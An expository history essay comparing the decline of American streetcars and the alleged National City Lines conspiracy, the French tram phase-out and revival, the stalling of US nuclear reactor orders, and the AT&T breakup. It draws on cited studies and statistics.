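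Slater shows that Snell got major facts wrong. Slater's own claim, that buses would have replaced streetcars even earlier under lighter regulation, is harder to prove. Passengers on newly converted routes may have liked the vehicles as much for being new as for being buses. Bianco reports that by the late 1930s motor buses were becoming the least popular and least profitable vehicle in the industry. She attributes the low profits to regulators requiring companies to serve thinly populated suburbs, where buses were the cheapest way to comply. These suburban routes would make buses look worse than they were, just as New York's crowded Manhattan routes would make them look better.

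The transit analyst David Jones suggests that General Motors wanted to sell diesel buses, which would explain the contracts without any plan to sell cars. The company introduced its diesel bus in the mid-1930s, and only seven operators bought it in the first year. It needed customers who would prove that the engine worked and who could not easily switch suppliers, and it gained them by investing in National. By 1940, 75 American companies ran 680 diesel buses, most of them made by General Motors. Jones thinks the main losers were rival bus makers and the trolleybus, which might have served some routes more cheaply.

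After the historian Robert Post attacked the theory in American Heritage, a reply in the magazine defended Snell. It said that the Justice Department officials Snell had interviewed were certain the companies meant to destroy the street railways. It added that this was not a crime, which would explain why nobody charged the companies with it. The officials' certainty is some evidence of intent, but they were prosecutors speaking many years after the trial, in interviews Snell conducted himself.

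### Cities that National never owned

In explaining what happened to streetcars, a company's motives matter less than whether its cities fared differently from others. In 1937, 39 American cities relied on streetcars alone. They made up 4 percent of cities with public transport, which implies a total of roughly 975. National's 45 cities were less than 5 percent of that total, but they included several large ones, so its share of the track was higher. Robert Post estimates that the alleged conspiracy reached about 10 percent of American transit systems.

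The dates are a bigger problem for the theory. Half of all cities with public transport had switched entirely to buses by 1937, two years before General Motors invested in National. General Motors' earlier holding company had converted three cities by then. In Honolulu, the main operator replaced its streetcars between 1933 and 1941, and its first replacement buses came from another manufacturer, Twin Coach. British operators had closed 57 street railways by 1939, and Slater notes that General Motors had no part in running buses there.

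Large cities are the better test because their busy lines had the best chance of surviving. The table gives the year the last streetcar ran in nine of them.

| City | National City Lines owned or controlled the system | Last streetcar |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland | Yes | 1948 |
| Cincinnati | No | 1951 |
| Minneapolis | No | 1954 |
| Detroit | No | 1956 |
| Chicago | No | 1958 |
| Washington | No | 1962 |
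| Los Angeles | Yes, until 1958 | 1963 |
| Baltimore | Yes | 1963 |
| St. Louis | Yes, until 1963 | 1966 |

Except for Oakland, National's cities kept their last streetcars longer than the other cities did. Public agencies closed the lines in Detroit and Chicago. In Washington, Congress required the new owner to switch to buses as a condition of its 1956 franchise.

This comparison has weaknesses. The date of a city's last streetcar does not show how much of the network had already closed. National, for example, announced soon after buying the Los Angeles Railway that it would scrap all but three of the railway's lines. National also looked for cities where streetcars were already failing, so even if its cities had converted faster than others, that alone would not have proved that National caused the difference. A stricter study would match cities by size, age of track and finances in 1937,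 and compare how many miles of line each lost per year. National may have closed some good lines years early, but the available evidence does not fit the claim that American streetcars would have survived without it.

Brian Cudahy (1998), in *General Motors and Mass Transit...Again*, replies to Slater that costs alone cannot explain the switch from streetcars to buses and that public policy also mattered, although he remembers the new buses as more comfortable and easier to board. Bianco goes further, blaming policy at least as much as the bus makers. Cities kept imposing a monopoly's duties on streetcar companies long after cars had ended their monopoly. They also spent tax money on roads while the companies paid for their own track and part of the paving. These policies could have led to the streetcars' decline without anyone intending it.

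### Paris and Toronto

France lost its trams almost as completely as the United States did, without an equivalent of National City Lines. Paris and London led the way in the 1930s, and most other French cities followed in the 1950s and 1960s, according to Passalacqua (2017), in *De quoi parle-t-on lorsque l'on parle de tramway en France*. French trams ran in ordinary traffic without their own lanes or priority. As the number of cars grew, the trams got stuck and drivers blamed them for the jams. People in wealthy districts had never wanted trams. In parts of Paris, the authorities had refused to allow overhead wires because of how they looked, so operators had to use more expensive and less effective power supplies. Passalacqua suspects that some of this opposition was really directed at the poorer suburban passengers whom cheap trams would bring in.

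The decision to remove trams from Paris was explicit. Operators began converting quiet suburban lines in 1925, where buses made sense. A trial in the Passy district in 1926 went badly because the buses were slower and less powerful than the trams. In 1929 the city council still voted to remove every tramway within the city limits in five years, as Fabric of Paris (2022) recounts. The council adopted this phase-out before buses had clearly proved themselves on busy routes. Passalacqua calls the bus's success a self-fulfilling prophecy, because buses could show their advantages only once the trams were gone.

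*The historical dismantling of tramways as a case of destabilisation and phase-out* (Turnheim, 2023) examines how French tramways were dismantled, whereas most research on changing large systems concentrates on building up the new technology. A substitution curve fitted to bus ridership in Paris in the 1930s would not show that the council had set the deadline for the phase-out.

Toronto faced many of the same pressures but kept its streetcars. The city had owned the system since 1921 and bought second-hand PCC cars cheaply from American cities that were closing their lines. In 1966 its transit commission planned to retire the streetcars by 1980, but a residents' campaign persuaded it to drop the plan in November 1972. Public ownership does not fully explain this, since public bodies closed the lines in Detroit, Chicago, Los Angeles and Paris. Toronto still had its track, cars and trained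 staff when opinion turned in favour of public transport, and by then most cities had none of these.

A few American cities, among them Boston, Philadelphia, San Francisco, Pittsburgh and Newark, kept some of their streetcar lines, often because the lines ran through tunnels. Bus exhaust was a problem in the tunnels, which also kept the streetcars out of traffic. Philadelphia kept some lines even though National had a stake in its system.

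### The return of trams

The French government began to promote trams again after the oil shock of 1973. Early in 1975 the junior transport minister, Marcel Cavaillé, invited manufacturers to design an electric vehicle on a fixed guideway that could run on both streets and reserved lanes. His officials avoided the word "tramway", which sounded old-fashioned. Alsthom won with a "modern tramway", but none of the cities the government had approached adopted it.

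Nantes, which was not on the government's list, opened the first line in 1985. Grenoble followed in 1987, after a referendum in 1983. According to The Urbanist, it had also considered a 35-kilometre elevated system with cars towed by cable. *The renaissance of tramways and urban redevelopment in France* (Boquet, 2017) connects the revival to reforms in the early 1980s that let local authorities make their own transport choices. Brest and Reims built trams only later, after Brest's voters rejected a line in 1990 and the mayor of Reims cancelled one in 1991 because he feared its effects on traffic and shops.

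Strasbourg's line, opened in 1994, changed the politics of trams by showing that a tram project could also redesign streets and add greenery. More than 20 French cities have built new systems since the mid-1980s, according to Railway Gazette. The Paris region had 12 lines and 156 kilometres of track in 2023, according to Fabric of Paris' *Tramways in Île-de-France* (2023).

The new trams have little in common with the old ones. An old French tram carried 30 to 40 people and waited in traffic, while a modern one carries about 200 on its own track. Cities brought trams back with public money and deliberately took road space from cars to make room for them.

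The conspiracy story itself helped the revival in the United States. Its most popular version is the 1988 film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, in which a villain buys the Los Angeles streetcars to close them. Richard Stanger, a veteran of the city's transit agencies, told the historian Ethan Elkind that the film helped persuade voters to approve a sales tax for transport in 1990.

Rebuilding has been expensive, but costs have varied widely. San Diego opened the first of the new American light rail systems in 1981, 32 years after its last streetcar, and paid about $86 million for 16 miles. Los Angeles opened a 22-mile line to Long Beach in 1990 for $877 million, or about $40 million a mile, much of it along the route that Pacific Electric's trains had used until 1961. Edinburgh closed its trams in 1956 and spent £776 million on the 14-kilometre line it opened in 2014. San Diego's line was cheap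 mainly because most of it used an existing freight railway, while Edinburgh had to move pipes and cables out from under streets where trams had run for decades.

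## American nuclear power stops growing, 1965 to 2026

American electric utilities stopped ordering nuclear reactors within about five years, whereas American cities took about fifty to lose their streetcars. Utilities placed 42 orders in 1973, four in 1975 and none from 1979 until this century, and they cancelled almost half of the reactors they had ordered. The system stagnated but was not dismantled, since most of the finished reactors kept running and nuclear power still supplies close to a fifth of the country's electricity.

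Reactor orders began to decline before the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, so the accident cannot have started that decline. People often blame it for the end of nuclear growth, and Hughes named it among the events that break a system's momentum.

### The fixed-price plants

A nuclear plant costs more to build than a coal plant but less to fuel, so its appeal depends on keeping construction cheap. Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, trace the boom to General Electric's December 1963 offer to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $132 per kilowatt of capacity. Coal plants then cost $110 to $160 per kilowatt, so for the first time a utility chose a reactor for economic reasons alone.

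Under a turnkey contract, the manufacturer designed the plant, built it, got it through licensing and paid for any overrun. By the middle of 1966, manufacturers had agreed to build 13 plants on these terms. The utilities paid $1.25 billion for plants that cost roughly $2.33 billion to build, so the manufacturers lost about $1 billion, although Montgomery and Quirk call such estimates educated guesses.

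By one common account, General Electric expected to lose money on Oyster Creek and break even by the third plant as its crews learned. Montgomery and Quirk doubt that the companies foresaw losses on this scale, because labour and licensing costs jumped only after 1966. They think the manufacturers were in effect paying to demonstrate that large reactors worked.

General Electric withdrew its turnkey offer in June 1966, but utilities kept ordering reactors. They ordered 49 in 1966 and 1967, most of them at their own risk, before anyone had finished a large plant under an ordinary contract. They used the turnkey prices as a guide. The plants they ordered in 1967 and 1968 and completed by January 1977 cost two and a half to three times the first estimates.

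### Orders and cancellations

The table uses figures from the *Annual Energy Review 2003*, a yearbook of the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US Department of Energy's statistical agency.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Reactors licensed to run at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| 1966 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| 1967 | 29 | 0 | 15 |
| 1968 | 16 | 0 | 13 |
| 1969 | 9 | 0 | 17 |
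| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 20 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 22 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 27 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 71 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 75 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 78 |

Utilities ordered 129 reactors from 1971 to 1974 but only 13 in the next four years, and they cancelled or indefinitely deferred all 13. By 2003 they had cancelled 124 of the 259 reactors ever ordered.

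### Slower demand

Utilities in the early 1970s mostly forecast demand by extending the past trend. Electricity use grew 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972 and 2.6 percent a year from 1973 to 1982, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

Demand doubles in 10 years at 7.1 percent annual growth and in 27 years at 2.6 percent. A utility with a peak load of 10,000 megawatts in 1973 that planned for the old rate of 7.1 percent would have expected to need about 19,900 megawatts in 1983. At 2.6 percent, it would have needed about 12,900. The difference is the output of six or seven large reactors. Plants already under construction kept opening, and the industry's spare capacity rose from about 21 percent of peak demand in 1973 to 33 percent in 1982.

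Utilities themselves pointed to demand most often. EIA's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) covers 100 reactors cancelled from 1972 to 1982 and counts how often utilities or state commissions gave each reason:

- lower forecasts of demand, for 52 reactors
- trouble raising money, for 44
- changing or uncertain regulation, for 38
- a lost cost advantage over other kinds of plant, for 18
- refusal of permission by a state, for 6

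Many reactors appear in more than one category. Companies also had a motive to blame outside events, and "poor management" is not one of the main categories. But federal auditors also listed slower demand growth first among five causes in GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980).

Slower demand affected every kind of power plant, but utilities cancelled only 39 coal, oil and gas units in the same years, totaling about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors. In 1982 they still planned to complete 43 gigawatts of coal plants between 1988 and 1991, but only 11 gigawatts of nuclear. Weak demand explains why utilities needed fewer plants, but not why they gave up the reactors first.

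### Construction costs and borrowing

The main difference was cost. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff calculated that, in 1982 dollars and excluding interest, a typical reactor cost $430 per kilowatt if completed in 1971 and $1,020 if completed in 1978. The real cost had therefore more than doubled before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Reactors due in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as those of 1971, while the cost of coal plants roughly tripled.

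Later reactors took more labour and material to build. Craft workers put in 3.5 hours per kilowatt on a plant begun in 1967, and an average of 21.6 hours on plants due for completion between 1982 and 1985. Electrical cable per megawatt rose about two and a half times.

Long projects also added interest. A plant's overnight cost is what it would cost if crews could finish it at once. For a plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion, the chapter's figures imply a final bill of $2.23 billion if the work takes 8 years and $3.33 billion if it takes 12. These totals are based on 7 percent inflation, nuclear parts and labour rising 2 points faster than that, and 12 percent interest. With general inflation removed, the bills are $1.30 billion and $1.48 billion, so four years of delay added about 14 percent to the real cost, far less than the growth in labour and materials did.

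Interest costs also weakened the utilities' ability to borrow. Investor-owned utilities raised 30 percent of their capital externally in 1965 and 53 percent in 1980. Almost 80 percent of utilities had one of the top two bond ratings at the start of the 1970s, but fewer than a quarter did by 1981. Their shares sold that year for an average of about 70 percent of book value, so issuing new shares to pay for a reactor hurt existing shareholders. Public bodies could borrow more easily, but their borrowing also had limits. A consortium in Washington State stopped work in 1982 on two reactors that were 26 and 17 percent complete, according to the trade magazine POWER (2018), and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds the next year.

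Owners who have already invested in a system normally have a reason to carry on, as streetcar companies with good track did. Cost-recovery and tax rules weakened that reason for utilities building reactors. Utilities had spent about $10 billion on the 100 cancelled reactors, and state commissions usually let them recover the money from customers over several years. Tax write-offs passed another part of the cost on to taxpayers. A company that cancelled a reactor could start recovering its money quickly, whereas one that postponed it had to keep paying to maintain a half-built plant.

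### Licensing and opposition

Licensing slowed sharply before orders collapsed. Montgomery and Quirk found that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 10.5 months for utilities that applied in 1966 to 37.7 months for those that applied in 1970. Opponents caused some of the delay, but the government's staff also could not keep up with the surge in applications. The average wait for uncontested applications rose from 8.7 months to 28.3, though only three of the 1970 applications were uncontested.

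In 1971 a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, had to weigh all of a plant's environmental effects. The case concerned the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. By October 1972 the ruling had delayed an estimated 48 plants. Montgomery and Quirk conclude that shortages of staff, labour and equipment drove costs up before 1970. They attribute later increases more to new safety and environmental requirements, many of which opponents had pressed for.

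Utilities caused some of the delay themselves. In 1974 they pushed back the schedules of over a third of the reactors they were building, mostly because of weak demand or lack of money.

Slower licensing may also have had benefits. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a statistical analysis of reactor licensing, links more intervention by a state to a longer wait for a licence, and a longer wait to fewer minor safety incidents once the reactor was running, after adjusting for its age and design. Reviewers may have caught faults, or the slower projects may have had more careful owners.

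Local opponents stopped some plants. Residents fought one in New York because they feared its waste heat would harm Cayuga Lake, and the utility cancelled it in 1972. In 1976 California barred new nuclear sites until the federal government settled what to do with spent fuel, and the ban helped end four projects. But even if all the state refusals were purely political, they account for only six of the 100 cancellations.

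### Three Mile Island

Orders for new reactors collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and about half of the 100 cancellations, 52 by EIA's count, also came before that year. The accident therefore cannot have caused the collapse in orders or those cancellations.

The Three Mile Island accident made things worse for the plants still under construction. Regulators issued no operating licences for ten months and then required approved evacuation plans. Utilities saw that an accident could disable a plant and cost over $1 billion to clean up, even if it hurt nobody outside. The accident probably contributed to some of the later cancellations, although demand forecasts were also still falling. The industry still finished many of the plants it had begun, and regulators gave full-power licences to 51 more reactors from 1980 onwards.

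It is harder to judge whether the accident prevented a recovery. Orders had recovered before, falling from 29 in 1967 to 9 in 1969 and then climbing to 42. Fourteen months before the accident, Montgomery and Quirk could not tell whether the new slump was "simply a hiatus before a new cyclical revival" or permanent. Utilities had so much spare capacity that they had little reason to order anything soon, so a quick revival was unlikely even without the accident.

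### Shoreham

These causes combined at the Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York. The Long Island Lighting Company proposed the plant in the 1960s at an expected cost of less than $100 million and received a construction permit in 1973. Design changes, poor productivity and new rules slowed the work. By 1983 the expected cost was $3,500 per kilowatt in 1982 dollars, over four times that of the cheapest plants of the period.

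The evacuation rule adopted after Three Mile Island gave opponents a way to block the plant. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that the area could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part in planning, and the governor supported it. The company had nearly finished the plant by 1984 but could not get permission to run it at full power.

Federal regulators granted the Shoreham plant on Long Island a full-power licence in April 1989. By then its owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, had agreed to give up the plant in return for higher electricity rates, and it shut the reactor two months later. New York State took over the plant for $1 and had it dismantled by 1994, leaving customers to pay off much of the roughly $5.5 billion bill.

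Local opposition, helped by the accident, decided the outcome at Shoreham. But the long construction delay gave opponents time to organise, and a plant completed in 1978 would probably have been running before the evacuation rule existed. Shoreham is also unusual because most abandoned reactors never got beyond planning or early construction.

### The 45 percent failure rate

Researchers who forecast how fast new energy technologies can spread now use the American reactor cancellations as a benchmark. Kazlou and colleagues (2024) reported a failure rate of 45 percent for 1972 to 1982. In *Beyond Aggregate Failure Rates*, Aksoy, Böse and colleagues object that a single figure leaves out when the trend changed, the reasons utilities gave and the economic conditions they faced. They examine the cancellations reactor by reactor alongside economic data.

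In EIA's older counts, the cancellation rate varies widely with the definition. Utilities cancelled about 110,000 of the 246,000 megawatts they had ordered since 1953, or 45 percent of capacity. By number of reactors, the rate was 40 percent, up from 21 percent at the end of 1978. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1974.

Many of the failures also cost little. Of the 100 cancelled reactors, 29 were cancelled before their owners applied for a construction permit, and construction had started on only 18. Of the 177 reactors that received a construction permit up to 2003, about a quarter never got a full-power licence. For forecasting how often started projects fail, a quarter is a better guide than 45 percent.

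### Regulators or managers

Supporters of nuclear power often blame regulators for its rising costs, and critics blame the companies. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and other indirect costs accounted for 72 percent of the rise in the cost of one standard Westinghouse reactor design from 1976 to 1987. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase in the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, between 1976 and 2017 to safety inspections and quality checks that interfered with work on site.

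The full effect of regulation is larger than that figure, since safety rules also influenced some of the design changes. But much of the waste had simpler causes. Surveys of craft workers found that they were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked tools or materials, had too little room, or got in the way of other crews.

*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates each party's share of the overruns by comparing two federal cost models of the same 1987 plant. The well-run version cost $1.46 billion before interest and took 72 months, and the typical version cost $2.53 billion and took 98. With interest, the difference was $1.31 billion. The paper attributes 40.6 percent of that difference to the design and management firms, 26.1 percent to construction subcontractors,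 22.2 percent to the regulator and 11.2 percent to equipment suppliers.

These shares depend on the team's assumptions about how competent each party was. When the team rated the subcontractors lower, the subcontractors' share rose to 38.2 percent. The comparison also leaves out whatever the rules of 1987 added to every plant, because both versions of the plant had to meet them.

Plant costs suggest that both sides are partly right. Duke Power expected to pay $840 per kilowatt for its McGuire reactors in North Carolina, compared with $3,500 at Shoreham, although the same federal regulator oversaw both plants. Labour costs in the Northeast explain some of the gap, but experience and management also explain a good deal of it. Good management could avoid the worst overruns, but McGuire, the cheapest plant of its generation, still cost nearly twice as much as a typical plant of 1971.

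The Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar view in *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984). It thought that enough utilities had built reactors at acceptable cost to show that the problems were solvable, and it recommended standard designs and better management. It also thought that utilities were unlikely to order more reactors before 2000 because demand, costs, regulation and public opinion were too uncertain, and they ordered none in that period.

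### The reactors that kept running

The industry's later growth came from generating more electricity at existing plants. The number of licensed reactors fell from a peak of 112 in 1990 to 104 in 2003, but their output rose from 577 billion kilowatt-hours in 1990 to 807 billion in 2010, when EIA put their share of US electricity at 19.6 percent.

Almost all the increase came from running the reactors more of the time. Their average capacity factor, the share of their maximum possible output that they actually produced, rose from 66 percent in 1990 to 91 percent in 2010. That was a 38 percent increase, while total capacity grew by only 1 percent. Operators had shortened the shutdowns for refuelling and repairs. Regulators also extended most reactors' licences from 40 years to 60.

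The paid-off plants were cheap to run, and utilities had already trained the staff. These same features had given the system momentum, and they kept it going for decades after it stopped expanding.

### Germany's phase-out

Germany closed reactors that were working well. A government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law in 2002 that limited their lifetimes. Angela Merkel's government extended them in 2010, when nuclear plants supplied over a fifth of German electricity. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the government reversed itself within months. Eight reactors stayed closed, and parliament set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022. The loss of Russian gas delayed the final closures until 15 April 2023.

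German opponents of nuclear power had campaigned for decades, entered government and written one phase-out law before Fukushima, so the accident revived an existing policy. Neither cost nor weak demand forced the phase-out. The owners' past investment did not keep the plants open, but it did give them a legal claim, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. American opponents won state restrictions and fights over individual plants such as Shoreham, but Congress never passed a phase-out.

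### The revival

Georgia Power and its partners built Vogtle 3 and 4, the first newly ordered American reactors to enter operation in decades. The company still had a regulated monopoly, which many utilities elsewhere had lost, and could charge its customers for financing during construction. The two reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024 and cost about $35 billion. The first estimate was $14 billion, according to Eash-Gates and colleagues. A similar project in South Carolina, VC Summer, stopped in 2017 after its owners had spent $9 billion.

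Electricity demand is growing again, partly because of data centres, and AI companies have begun to sign long contracts for nuclear power. Most of the largest early deals involved existing plants. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Meta signed a 20-year agreement in June 2025 with a working plant in Illinois, and Google signed an agreement that October to reopen the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. Federal regulators returned the Palisades plant in Michigan, closed in 2022, to operating status in August 2025.

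In May 2025 President Trump set a goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, up from about 100, with ten large reactors under construction by 2030. The 2050 goal would require adding about 12 gigawatts a year for 25 years. The most the industry ever added in one year was 9.7 gigawatts, in 1985, according to the EIA.

New construction has been small so far. Kairos Power began work in 2024 on a test reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and TerraPower broke ground the same year on a 345-megawatt plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming, which it hopes to finish around 2030. No company had started building another large reactor like Vogtle's by the beginning of 2026.

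## The breakup of the Bell System, 1949 to 2006

Slowing demand and rising costs ended reactor orders, but the Bell telephone system faced neither. Its parent, American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), was the largest company in the world in January 1982, when it agreed to give up about three-quarters of its assets. Telephone service continued without a break, so the breakup was a reconfiguration. It was also deliberate, as government lawyers had first asked a court to split the company in 1949.

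### One owner for the whole network

The Bell System had four main parts. Local operating companies ran the lines into homes and offices, and a division called Long Lines carried calls between cities. Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Laboratories did the research. In 1974 Bell had more than 85 percent of local service, 85 percent of long distance and 82 percent of telephone equipment, according to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022). Bell employed a million people, and its revenue was 1.7 percent of American GDP, compared with 1.3 percent for Apple in 2020.

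AT&T considered itself a natural monopoly, a business in which one company can serve everybody more cheaply than several could. It also defended its monopoly by pointing to its prices. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, AT&T charged more than cost for long-distance calls, city service and business lines, and used the surplus to keep local, rural and household service cheap. A rival would go after the services priced above cost first, and AT&T would then have to raise its other prices. Millions of customers, and the regulators who answered to them, therefore had a reason to want the monopoly left alone. So did the Defense Department, since Bell Labs had worked on radar during the Second World War and Bell later ran the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory.

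### The 1949 suit and the 1956 decree

The Justice Department sued AT&T in January 1949, accusing it of monopolizing telephone equipment. The department wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and divide it into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy its equipment by competitive bidding and license its patents.

AT&T asked the Defense Department for help, according to Judge Harold Greene's 1982 opinion in the later case, *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co.* AT&T's chief lawyer wrote in a memorandum that Attorney General Herbert Brownell had told him in June 1953 that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case". The secretary of defense then sent Brownell a letter, which AT&T had drafted, saying that splitting off Western Electric would harm the nation's vital interests.

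The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric. In return, it had to stay out of every business except regulated communications, and had to license its existing patents free of charge and its later ones for reasonable royalties. A House subcommittee investigated the settlement and concluded in 1959 that it was "devoid of merit".

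The patent terms did have a large effect, though in other industries. They opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with about 70,000 patents owned by others, matched by year, technology class and number of earlier citations. A later patent has to cite the inventions it builds on, so citations are a rough count of follow-on work. The two groups received citations at the same rate until 1954. Bell's patents then pulled ahead, and over the first five years other companies cited them 17 percent more than they would have otherwise. Start-ups and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase.

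None of the gain in citations occurred in telephone equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. Anyone could now use Bell's inventions to build a telephone, but the Bell companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones. Electronics firms outside the telephone industry faced no such barrier, and Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, credited the lawsuit with helping the American semiconductor industry get started. The published version of Watzinger and colleagues' paper (2020) reports the same pattern. Citations are a noisy measure, partly because patent examiners add some of them, but noise would not explain a gain in every field except the one where Bell controlled the customers.

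### Rival equipment

Bell's control over what customers could attach to the network lasted another 12 years. Thomas Carter of Dallas invented the Carterfone, which connected a two-way radio to the telephone network. An operator laid a telephone handset in its cradle, and a circuit switched on the radio transmitter whenever the person on the telephone spoke. Carter's company sold about 3,500 between 1959 and 1966. AT&T's tariff, the published terms of its service, banned any attachment the telephone company had not supplied, and AT&T cut off customers who used a Carterfone. Carter sued, and the courts referred the question to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated interstate telephone service.

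AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the network unless it controlled every part of it. The commission rejected this argument in June 1968. Its decision, *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson, 1968), struck down the tariff because it banned harmless devices along with harmful ones. AT&T could still set technical standards to protect the network.

AT&T replaced the ban with a rule that customers could connect other equipment only through a protective coupler, which the company supplied and charged for. According to a 1969 FCC order, the new tariff still required customers to get any dialing device, including the ordinary telephone, from the telephone company. Some of the engineers' worries were sincere, but military bases and television networks had connected their own equipment for years without trouble. The historian Peter Temin thinks charging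 for the couplers was a serious mistake, and he writes in *Did regulation keep pace with technology?* that it made AT&T look like an enemy of progress in all its later disputes. By 1979 the FCC was registering approved equipment instead, and the couplers were unnecessary.

### MCI

Microwave Communications, Inc. (MCI), a company with almost no staff or money, challenged the Bell System in long distance. In 1963 it asked the FCC for permission to build a chain of microwave radio towers between St. Louis and Chicago and rent capacity to businesses with offices in both cities.

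AT&T called this cream-skimming. Suppose a call between the two cities costs AT&T 20 cents to carry and it charges 50, using the other 30 to keep rural lines cheap. A newcomer with no rural lines could spend 25 cents on the same call, charge 40 and take the customer, even though it was less efficient.

The FCC approved MCI's line in 1969 by four votes to three, with the chairman voting against. Kenneth Cox, one of the commissioners who favoured competition, left shortly afterwards to work for MCI. By the middle of 1970 the commission had almost 2,000 applications for similar lines, most from MCI's affiliates and one other firm, and decided to approve the whole class. Its staff expected only 3 percent of AT&T's revenue to be at risk.

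MCI soon went beyond private lines. Its Execunet service, proposed in 1974, let anyone make an ordinary long-distance call by dialing an access code first. The FCC objected that it had never authorized this, but a federal appeals court ruled against the agency in 1977. In a second ruling, the court ordered AT&T to connect MCI's calls to AT&T's local lines. Temin thinks most of the commissioners who let MCI in never intended to open the whole long-distance market.

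### The trial before Judge Greene

The Justice Department filed its second suit on 20 November 1974. It accused Bell of using its local lines to shut out rivals by refusing to connect other long-distance carriers and other makers' equipment, and by steering its own purchases to Western Electric. The department wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric and the local companies. The 1956 settlement had embarrassed the department's antitrust lawyers, and MCI was pressing them to act. William Saxbe, the attorney general, also hoped to restore public confidence in the department after the Watergate scandal.

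Arguments over jurisdiction and documents took up most of the next four years. Greene took over the case in 1978 and made the two sides narrow their differences in stages until 82 disputes remained. The trial opened on 15 January 1981, five days before Ronald Reagan became president.

Much of the new administration wanted to end the case. The Defense Department again argued that a breakup would endanger national security, and a task force from several departments recommended that Reagan have the suit dropped. The decision fell to William Baxter, a law professor who now ran the antitrust division, and he promised to litigate "to the eyeballs". Baxter thought the trouble came from combining regulated and unregulated businesses. Regulators let a local telephone company charge enough to cover its costs. If the same owner also makes telephones, it can book some of the factory's costs to local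 service, whose customers have no other provider, and then undersell other manufacturers. Baxter therefore wanted to separate the two kinds of business.

The government called nearly 100 witnesses. In September 1981 Greene refused to dismiss the case, writing that the evidence showed Bell had broken the antitrust laws "in a number of ways over a lengthy period of time". AT&T could still answer that evidence, and it called about 250 witnesses. On 8 January 1982, with less than two weeks of its defence left, the company settled. The Justice Department dropped its long-running case against IBM the same day.

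### Why AT&T agreed

AT&T's managers expected to lose the antitrust case, and they cared most about keeping Western Electric and Bell Labs. The local companies were worth less to them because local service made a profit only with a subsidy from long distance, and MCI was already putting pressure on the prices that funded it. AT&T had also sought a gentler solution from Congress. The Senate passed a bill in October 1981, but Representative Tim Wirth of Colorado opposed it and introduced a harsher one.

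The settlement also offered AT&T a way into computing. In 1956 its managers had not much minded giving up computers, but by 1981 they could see IBM and Xerox growing rich in a market AT&T could not enter. The government agreed to cancel the 1956 decree, and AT&T agreed to divest its local companies by giving their shares to its own shareholders. Most of the press thought AT&T had won.

AT&T had little success in computing. It bought the computer maker NCR in 1991 and spun it off five years later, after heavy losses.

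The two sides tried to avoid a full review by filing the deal as a change to the 1956 decree. Greene called their legal reasoning "disingenuous" at best and insisted on hearing from the public. More than 600 comments arrived. He then made changes that mostly helped the local companies, which got the profitable Yellow Pages directories and the right to sell telephones, though not to make them. He also barred AT&T from electronic publishing over its own lines for at least seven years. He approved the revised decree on 24 August 1982.

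### Dividing a working network

The separation took effect on 1 January 1984. Gilroy (1984), in *The American Telephone and Telegraph Company Divestiture*, reports that the system had $150 billion in assets and 87 million lines just before the breakup. The 22 local companies that AT&T wholly owned became seven regional holding companies, soon known as the Baby Bells, each with between $15 billion and $21 billion in assets. AT&T kept long distance, Western Electric, Bell Labs, its international business and the telephones that customers rented. It expected to have $34 billion in assets and 373,000 employees in 1984.

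The planners had to separate local from long-distance service, which had run over the same wires and through the same buildings, and they did this by geography. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) divided the Bell territory into exchange areas, each covering places with common social and economic ties. In general, no area could cross a state line or include a large part of a second metropolitan area. A local company could carry calls only within an exchange area. For a call to another area, the local company carried the call to a handover point, a long-distance carrier took it to the other area, and the local company there delivered it.

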